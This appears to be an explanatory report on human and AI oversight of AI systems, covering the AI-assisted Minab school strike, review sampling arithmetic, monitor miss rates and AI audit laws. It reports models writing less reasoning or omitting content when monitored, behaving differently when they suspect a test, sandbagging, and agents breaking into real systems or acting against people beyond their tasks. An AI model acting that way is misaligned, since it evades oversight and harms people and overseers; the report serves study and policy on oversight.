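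The experiment was small, and participants knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Errors would be rarer in real use, and I expect reviewers would become less alert to them, although this experiment didn't test that.

Telling reviewers to be more skeptical is only a partial remedy, because they can also overrule a system that is right. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce errors and biases of its own. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* says that analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation. To know that, they need some evidence that didn't come from the machine, such as the mammogram the radiologists had.

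### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a software platform that combines intelligence and command information and uses AI to help select targets. Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

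On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab, killing about 120 children. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission put the total deaths at 157 and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime.

The most detailed accounts of the cause of the school strike come from Bloomberg, which spoke to people familiar with an unpublished Pentagon investigation. Ведомости's *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), a Russian summary of its report, lists outdated intelligence and satellite images, and excessive trust in AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter, adds staffing cuts from the same report. Bloomberg also reported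 that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

One of the errors apparently dated back to 2019, when an American analyst noticed that a site listed as a naval facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard was a school. The analyst recorded the correction in a tool that wasn't connected to the official database for planning strikes, so it never reached the commanders. I would treat these details with some caution, because they come from a summary of Bloomberg's reporting that a forum user, E. Pluribus Unum (2026), reposted. But ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a Wall Street Journal report, also describes an analyst's warning that went unheeded.

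Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely done what they were programmed to do and that people may have been unable to keep up. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a human had made the final decision. President Trump said in June that he had seen nothing to make him think the missile was American, which contradicts what the investigators reportedly found.

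Apart from Trump's, these accounts are mostly compatible. If the database listed a school as a naval base, the software could work as designed and still recommend bombing it. An officer could then see a naval base in the record and approve the strike. So even if a human made the decision, that person may not have had a chance to find the mistake. To find it, the officer would have needed a recent satellite image or the analyst's correction, and time to look at it.

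The official findings might settle some of this, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. It opened the investigation in March and interviewed service members who took part in the strike, and Bloomberg's sources said it finished in April. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The military also delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN.

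Outsiders therefore have no official account of what Maven displayed about the site, who approved the strike, how long that person had to decide, or whether anyone checked a newer image. The Pentagon also has not said how many of Maven's recommendations people rejected. A rejection rate near zero would be a good reason to investigate whether officers were approving targets automatically, though it wouldn't prove that they were.

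In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early American use of military AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm. Such a reduction might make faster targeting easier to defend.

### The arithmetic of attention

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but each review could have taken longer than that, because planners could have prepared many of the targets before the war and many people could have worked at once.

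Careful review of 1,000 decisions, at thirty minutes each, would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. The American military could staff that. A command that cut the review to five minutes would need only about 10 shifts, which must be tempting on a busy day. More time helps only if reviewers use it to look at information they haven't already seen. Someone who spent half an hour rereading the database entry for Minab would still have seen the site listed as a naval base.

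Coding agents and other AI services take too many actions for people to review them all, so organizations review a sample. If reviewers look at a random 5% of actions and recognize 60% of the faults they see, their chance of catching any particular fault is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%.

Reviewers are more likely to catch at least one mistake if the system makes many. If it makes 50 independent mistakes and reviewers have a 3% chance of catching each one, the chance that they miss all of them is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%, so they have about a 78% chance of catching at least one.

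| Share of actions reviewed | Chance of catching one particular fault | Chance of catching at least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 78% |
| 20% | 12% | 99.8% |
| 100% | 60% | Nearly 100% |

Sampling is therefore a good way to discover that a system has a recurring problem. It does much less for the people affected, because the 5% sample catches on average only one or two of the 50 faults. It is almost useless for catching a single catastrophic mistake, which even a review of every decision would miss 40% of the time.

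The 78% also depends on the faults being independent. Suppose all 50 are of the same kind, and there is a 60% chance that the reviewers can recognize that kind. Otherwise they miss every one. Then the chance of catching at least one drops to about 55%, however carefully they choose the sample. A shared error in a database would produce faults like these.

Automation bias reduces the 60% as well. If reviewers recognized only 20% of faults, roughly the rate for the least experienced radiologists when the suggestion was wrong, they would catch a particular fault 1% of the time and at least one of 50 faults about 39% of the time.

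### Less reasoning to read

People who review an AI agent's actions also want to know why it took them, and its chain of thought has been one of the best places to look, though it was never fully reliable. One developer in the Microsoft study said that about 10% of the time, the agent was wrong about why it had done something but still sounded confident.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 interviews with experts to assess how oversight was likely to change. AISI's tests have since confirmed much of the concern about oversight. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues,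 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

AISI summarized the results on December 2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures. Without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

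The minutes are rough estimates of difficulty, not measurements of the model's speed. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by an outside group that used a wider range of tasks, gives a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade.

A reviewer can check a math answer without seeing the steps, but an agent's decision to close a customer's account is harder to judge if the agent hasn't recorded its reasons, because the same action could follow from sound evidence or a misreading. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company told Axios, for *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), that Astra writes out its reasoning less often but that nobody intended this.

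Models also write differently when their input indicates that someone is reading. 凤凰网 reports that in OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they had information that a monitor was in use. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but it has no data on how often this happens in ordinary use.

The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning to carry out. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

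### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In one of AISI's alignment tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer in the results than it is. The 96% figure doesn't show that this happened, since a model can wonder whether it is in a test and still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic uses a stricter measure, which cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looks for signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. Anthropic found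 such signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

The 43% is more worrying than the 96%, because it concerns the model's choices and not only its thoughts. But cheema points out that Anthropic says almost nothing about which way the choices changed or by how much. The 43% might include both a model that refuses a harmful request because it suspects a test and one that mentions its suspicion and carries on.

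Evaluation awareness makes it more important to review real use, where the model's actions have real consequences and reviewers don't have to stage a convincing test. It may also help reviewers a little, because a model that can't distinguish real work from a test has a reason to behave well in both. But nobody should rely on the model remaining unable to tell the difference.

### AI monitors

A researcher quoted by Axios said that agents generate so much activity that people can't realistically monitor them without using more AI. Developers have largely accepted this. AISI says it is typical for one leading model to review another's actions and reasoning and stop it before it causes harm. OpenAI monitors all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools.

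Anthropic's search for past incidents shows both the reach and the weaknesses of AI review. In the summer of 2026, the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. The company announced three incidents in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

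Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. At five minutes per flagged transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 767,000 hours, or more than 380 working years.

No human team could have done this in a few weeks. But Claude read only what the first scan selected, so it couldn't catch incidents the scan missed. It may also share some blind spots with the other Claude models it was reviewing. The search took place months after the January incident, too late to prevent it.

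Real-time monitors also miss some actions they should block. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier that approves some of Claude Code's actions let through about one in six of a small set of real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It rarely blocked harmless actions. A company has to weigh missed cases against harmless actions blocked by mistake.

False alarms matter because a person usually has to sort them out. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The monitor will flag 90 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 840 hours, and more than 99% would turn out to be harmless. This is about a hundredth of the work of reviewing every action, but it trains reviewers to expect a false alarm.

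### Delays and the power to stop

An organization can require a delay before actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a database, while letting actions such as reading files proceed immediately. An agent might mark files for deletion and remove them a day later, or prepare a payment that goes out after an hour. The delay gives a reviewer time to get evidence from another source, and it lets the organization concentrate its reviewers on a small share of actions.

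A delay helps only if someone reviews the decision during it. It also slows the system down, and speed is often the reason for using AI. Soldiers may lose a moving target if they wait, but that argument is much weaker for a building, which will still be there after someone has checked a new satellite image. Software designers also have to decide in advance which actions are irreversible, and they will get some of these wrong. For example, they may treat sending an e-mail as trivial and overlook that it could contain a customer's medical records.

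Reviewers also need the authority to stop the system. AISI used that authority after one of its cybersecurity tests, in which AI agents with internet access took action against real people, beyond anything their task required. The institute paused its riskiest tests, and it needed no outside permission because it was running them itself. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet access, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs the tests.

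The analyst who reportedly identified the school in Minab had no way to take it off the target list. Other reviewers may have the formal power to refuse but good reasons not to use it. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told O'Connor that militaries mainly use these targeting systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible. An officer in such an operation who stops to question one target in fifty slows down everyone else. Reviewers are more likely to use their authority if their superiors expect some refusals and don't judge reviewers by how many approvals they give.

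Stopping a system also can't reverse what it has already done, and halting an agent while it is moving data may leave the data in a worse state than before.

An organization can measure how well its reviewers catch faults by planting some among the real cases. Airports test X-ray screeners this way, inserting images of weapons into scans of ordinary luggage. A company could use the same method to replace the assumed 60% in the calculation above with a measured rate, at least for the kinds of faults it thought to plant.

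## Laws and agreements that require audits

METR could examine Anthropic's research because Anthropic voluntarily gave it access. A law can make audits mandatory, but lawmakers then have to decide which companies need one, who may carry it out, and what happens after a bad result. New York City has required audits of hiring software since July 2023, but few employers there have published one.

### New York City's hiring law

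Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates about the tools.

The auditor's main job is to calculate impact ratios. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines an impact ratio as the rate at which a tool selects people of one race or gender, divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool recommends 60 of 300 men (20%) and 30 of 200 women (15%) for an interview, the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish the 0.75 and keep using the tool, though it risks a lawsuit under older discrimination laws.

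The audit covers only race and gender, so a tool that rejected everyone over fifty could get perfect ratios. Many employers don't record applicants' race and gender, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, so an auditor may have little data to analyze. The city's rules specify which figures to report, but as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, they leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

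The law's biggest weakness is that employers decide whether it applies to them. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and an employer can say that its recruiters make the decisions and the software only helps. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers as a job applicant would, and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Nobody could tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that it didn't need one.

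Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. Most hiring software may be fair by this measure, but an employer that gets a bad result can also conclude that the law doesn't cover its tool and publish nothing, much as a company with bad results could have quietly left METR's pilot. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) later searched for every public report up to November 2024 and found only 44, covering 116 audits. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published one.

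The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, which works poorly when applicants don't know that software screened them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective," according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to a compliance guide, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations that the department had missed, while the department had found one. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations.

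Even an employer that the department catches may not mind much, since penalties start at $500, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026).

### California and New York: disclosure without an audit

The newer state laws apply to developers of the most capable models and use numerical thresholds to identify them. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and reserve their heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Companies therefore have less room than New York City employers to argue that the law doesn't apply to them.

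California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, and to report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law requires an audit. SB 53 requires a company to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but doesn't require it to use any.

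*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to generate evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and lets the government verify what they say. The report concedes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluation and assessment. Otherwise, the state will depend heavily on companies' own accounts.

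### Illinois: an annual audit from 2028

Illinois went further in July 2026 with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which requires a large developer to hire a third party every year, starting in 2028, to audit its compliance with the act's requirements on safety frameworks.

The auditor must have experience with experts in the safety of these models. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The act mentions materials but not the model, so an auditor who wanted to test the model would have to argue that it was reasonably necessary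 too.

The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain any important deviations, assess the company's internal controls and describe the audit methods. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The company makes the redactions itself, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow.

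State officials also get the redacted copy. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to read the full report, although the company must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The act exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected that officials might obtain one. Still, an official who suspects that a company has used a redaction to hide something may have to start by asking the company for the full report.

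A company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the state's attorney general can sue.

The act also leaves the company to write the framework that the auditor checks. It lists ten subjects to cover, such as how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and how it protects unreleased weights, but sets no safety standard. Suppose a company promises to delay any model that scores above 80 on a test of dangerous knowledge. The auditor can check that the company ran the test and respected the limit, but the company can pass even if 50 would have been a safer limit. This gives companies a reason to promise little, although they have to publish the framework, and a vague one could embarrass them.

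The 10²⁶ threshold leaves another gap. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it, even if the later stages of training count toward the total, as they do in Illinois. Anthropic might have to hire an auditor because of one very large model, but the framework the auditor checks need not cover the models most customers use.

The act protects safety staff who report dangers or violations to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company. It does not list the outside auditor among these recipients, so an employee who gave the auditor a document without permission might have to rely on other laws for protection.

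### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply, but those that don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws, so the Act covers many models that those laws do not.

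Companies that sign the code promise to have qualified outside evaluators test such a model. They can skip this if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe enough, or if they looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators should get "appropriate" access, information and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not explain what "appropriate" means in practice.

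The company sends a detailed report on the model to the EU's AI Office and, where necessary, publishes a summary. If it breaks the AI Act, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, a hundred times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

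| Rule | Who audits | What the auditor may see | What the public gets | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Nobody has to | No rule | The company's framework and its reports on new models | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Nobody has to | No rule | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, SB 315, audits from 2028 | A third party that the company hires each year | All reasonably necessary materials, under the company's security rules | A summary and a redacted report | $1 million, then $3 million |
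| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators that the company chooses, with exceptions | "Appropriate" access and information | A summary, where necessary | 3% of turnover or €15 million, for breaking the AI Act |

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary agreement. It is formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, promised to set up internal controls and have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would review the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

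The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to hire the auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, 2026. By the end of January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their controls, and they will "aim" to have the board committee meet. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

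The published terms don't specify which records or models the auditor can examine, whether any of the findings will be made public, or what makes an auditor independent. For example, Anthropic already pays Accenture to evaluate it from the inside, and it is unclear whether Accenture would qualify as independent. Trump called the agreement only "morally binding," so a company that breaks it faces no penalty.

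Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was skeptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. But the accord may matter because it applies to companies that have not given outsiders access before, and it takes effect a year before the Illinois audits. According to the accord, these steps might also eventually become law. But if the auditors' findings go only to the boards, lawmakers will have little evidence about whether the audits worked.

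### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under the draft, a federal official would license "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* says the audits would take place twice a year and that the organizations would have some protection from lawsuits.

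These verifiers would do more than the Illinois auditor. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says the verifiers would have to test the models with their own methods, and compares this to a crash test. Fathom is an advocacy group that promotes such organizations. If a verifier found a serious danger, attorneys general could ask a court to stop the model. The July text of the U.S. House bill *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines a safety framework in the same words as the Illinois act.

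In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

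Anthropic's approach has some advantages. A licensing office could take years to set up, so evaluators could start sooner without a license requirement. Requiring a court's approval protects companies from officials who might block a model for political reasons. But "imminent" is a demanding standard. An auditor might show that a model gives real help to people who want to make a biological weapon and still be unable to show that anyone is about to use it. Fathom had earlier said that Anthropic's policy framework went further than the Great American AI Act on this point, because it would let the government block or deter the release of a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. The leaked bill seems more cautious than the framework.

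A broad federal override could also cancel the Illinois audit before it begins. Illinois already plans to let companies comply by following a federal system instead, if that system is at least as strict.

### One claim at seven levels

An "independent audit" can mean a few days of questions or months inside a company, so two research groups have proposed scales for telling readers which kind they are getting. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access to a model, AL1 to AL3, and match them to the European code's vague standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

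Suppose a company claims that its new model can't give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon.

At AL1, an auditor has black-box access and little background information. The auditor could ask the model a few hundred questions and have biologists judge the answers. One really useful answer would disprove the claim. If the model refused every time, the auditor would know that the safeguards had withstood those questions, but not whether the model had the dangerous knowledge. The company could help by also providing a version that doesn't refuse.

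AL2 gives the auditor substantial additional information and some access to the model's internal quantities, such as the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Suppose the model gets a multiple-choice question about a dangerous procedure wrong, but assigns 46% to the wrong answer and 45% to the right one. A slightly different question could bring out the right answer, a risk the auditor could miss by reading only the model's text. The auditor could also read the company's own test results and focus on whatever the company had neglected.

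At AL3, the auditor has white-box access and comprehensive information, roughly what the successful teams had in Anthropic's hidden-objective experiment. The auditor could fine-tune the model on a few correct answers and see whether its scores jump, which would suggest that it had been withholding the knowledge. The auditor could also check the training data to see whether the company had removed the most dangerous material, as it might have claimed. If a determined effort still brought out nothing useful, the company's claim would have decent support.

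All of this assumes that the company gave the auditor the right model and honest documents. The Assurance Levels concern how much an auditor has to take on trust and how much of the company the audit covers.

An AAL-1 audit relies heavily on what the company says and mainly describes one system. Auditors might conclude that the model gave no meaningful help in the tests, assuming the company plans to release that same model with the safeguards it described. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for developers of frontier models.

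At AAL-2, a recommended near-term goal for the leading companies, the auditor sees more private information and looks at the company as a whole. For the biological weapons claim, the auditor might interview the people who ran the tests and ask whether the company uses a version without safeguards internally. Information security would also matter, because anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards.

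An AAL-3 auditor would take less for granted and might independently verify that customers receive the model that passed the tests. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception, such as a model prepared specially for the audit or a second set of test results that the company hid. Brundage and colleagues say neither level is feasible yet.

An audit can score high on one scale and low on the other. For example, a company could give an auditor the full weights of a doctored model, which would be AL3 access but provide little assurance. The Illinois audit does not match either scale exactly. The auditor must examine the company's internal controls, as in AAL-2, but on the biological weapons claim the audit would mainly establish whether the company had run the tests it promised in its framework.

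### Finding enough auditors

METR's study of Anthropic covered one main question and took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. If each of the ten subjects in an Illinois framework took as much effort, annual audits of six companies would require about 30 person-years. The twice-yearly audits in the federal draft would double that.

More staff won't solve the problem of how to test AI models reliably. A large accounting firm could easily spare 60 people, but few of them would know how to tell whether a model is hiding an ability, and even specialists disagree about how to measure this. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls effective assessment an open technical and policy problem, because it is hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

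Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation program with several tiers and specialties, and suggest that firms form consortia so that no single auditor has to be expert in everything. This seems sensible, since a security firm can examine how a company protects its model weights without knowing much about biology. Illinois requires competent auditors but doesn't say who will judge their competence. Two California legislators have proposed safety standards for outside assessments, according to MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026). Accreditation would help only if the standard were strict enough that companies couldn't buy a certificate from people who fill out checklists, but a strict standard might leave too few auditors at first.

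People who understand these models tend to have worked for the companies that make them, or to go there next. *Trust but Verify* notes that one of its authors has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI since they worked on it. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction. That would make audits more trustworthy, but it would shrink an already small pool of experts.

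### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois the company chooses and pays its auditor. The act bans payments that depend on the result, but an auditor will still know that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh, and a company can look for a firm known for leniency. The ban on financial interests should stop an auditor from owning shares in the company. But the act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether the ban covers an auditor that buys a lot of the company's products, as Accenture does from Anthropic.

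Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. They compare the nonprofit to the board that oversees financial auditors in the United States. New York's experience supports this kind of oversight, because the city's poor enforcement became clear only after the Comptroller's staff repeated some of the city's work.

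They also call for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. Illinois has a possible model, since it will charge large developers for the cost of administering the act. The state could use a similar fee to pay for the audits and assign the auditors itself. A company could then no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract. The state might choose auditors badly or for political reasons, but a rotating list of accredited firms would limit that risk.

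The federal draft's protection from lawsuits would encourage more firms to become verifiers, since a firm that approved a model later involved in a disaster could otherwise face ruinous claims. But it would also reduce the threat of being sued, which helps keep auditors careful when clients want a quick approval. Protecting only auditors who had followed accepted methods would keep some of that pressure, once such methods exist.

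### Audits that go out of date

Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. An annual audit can work reasonably well for things that change slowly, such as whether safety staff have the authority to delay a release, but much less well for the models themselves. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, so an audit of its best model at the start of the year would have been out of date by the end.

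Testing each model before its release gives evaluators little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest evaluations on their scale last more than 20 business days, which gives evaluators time to design new tests and rerun those that fail. Companies object that long evaluations occupy their staff and can delay a launch. That objection is weaker when a company has already been using the model internally for weeks or months, because evaluators could start during that period.

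*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes combining occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after a major release or incident. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse if those conditions changed. For the biological weapons claim, the conditions could include the fingerprint of the tested weights and a list of the safeguards in place. If the company then turned off a filter, the audit would no longer count as evidence for the claim, even if the certificate had ten months left.

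## A proposal to make nearly all AI research public

The audit laws let a few approved people see a company's evidence and give everyone else a summary. Total Research Transparency, a proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would make most of that evidence public. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for an earlier scenario about fast AI progress, calls the new scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2040* centers on Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China regulate advanced AI together.

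Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. In the scenario, it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. *AI 2040 Plan A thread* lists six authors, including Romeo Dean, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who also proposed the public compute reports. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author, said in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox that the plan's first principle is to buy time and its second is total research transparency.

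Under the proposal, the public could see almost all the code, algorithms and experiments of the leading AI companies as soon as they exist. Model weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information would stay secret.

### Two kinds of data center

Companies would train models and run experiments only in research data centers. They would still own and operate the centers, but on shared campuses where American and Chinese auditors had installed monitoring devices. The auditors and devices would make sure that each company's machines logged what they did.

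Customers would use finished models through separate inference data centers, which could run only approved models. Anyone could send in any request, but only output that the monitors had verified as a model's answer could leave. This is meant to stop a thief from sending out a model's weights disguised as a reply.

An AI that does AI research needs direct access to research computers, so it would have to stay in a research center, under the strictest controls. Models that help build robots or study dangerous viruses could run in the inference centers, but the operator would have to log their work. Guards would carry those logs to the research centers on physical storage so that safety researchers could study them.

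Inside a research center, information would go into three databases.

| Database | What it holds | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Weights, activations, some datasets and some training settings | No person, inside or outside the company |
| Transparent internal | Everything else, including code, prompts and chains of thought | People working inside the secure area |
| Transparent public | Everything that enters or leaves the center, including researchers' commands and the public's requests | Everyone |

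A company researcher who works from an office elsewhere would have to use the same public channel as a student or a competitor. The public could eventually get anything in the second database if somebody asked for it.

The logs are only as reliable as the monitoring. To leave out a training run, a company would have to get past inspectors from two rival governments, each of which would want to catch the other side cheating. But if the two governments agreed to hide something, outsiders would have no separate record to check, an exception the proposal acknowledges.

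### Asking a question and running an experiment

Suppose a university researcher suspects that a company's training punishes a model for writing down doubts about its instructions. METR had to justify questions like this in advance and then wait for the companies' official answers. Under the plan, the researcher could request the training code, or have an AI inside the research center search the internal database and write a two-page report. The request and the report would go into the public database, which anyone could read for free.

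The researcher could also buy computing time at the center. They might take a copy of the model from halfway through its training, continue training it without the punishment, and compare the two versions. Neither the researcher nor the company's own staff would ever see the weights.

The proposal would give outsiders much better access than most auditors get today. Members of the public could fine-tune a leading model, and fine-tuning is how one of the underperforming models was exposed in the British sandbagging game.

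The training data is a bigger problem because the plan would put much of it in the opaque database, and searching the data was one of the best ways to find the hidden aim in Anthropic's audit experiment. The authors had argued that code and data are easier to audit than weights. When a reader replied that they would prefer the weights because more of today's tools work on them, one of the authors conceded that most of the data would be hidden and that only AI could audit it fully. An outsider looking for a secret loyalty, such as a model's hidden preference for its maker's interests, would therefore have to trust the AI that searched the data.

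Cost would also keep some people out. Anyone may buy compute, but a large experiment on a leading model could be well beyond a university department's budget.

### One megabyte a second

To protect the weights, the plan limits the data leaving a research center to about one megabyte per second. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, or a million megabytes. Sending it out would take a million seconds, or about 12 days. A compressed copy a tenth of that size would take a little over a day.

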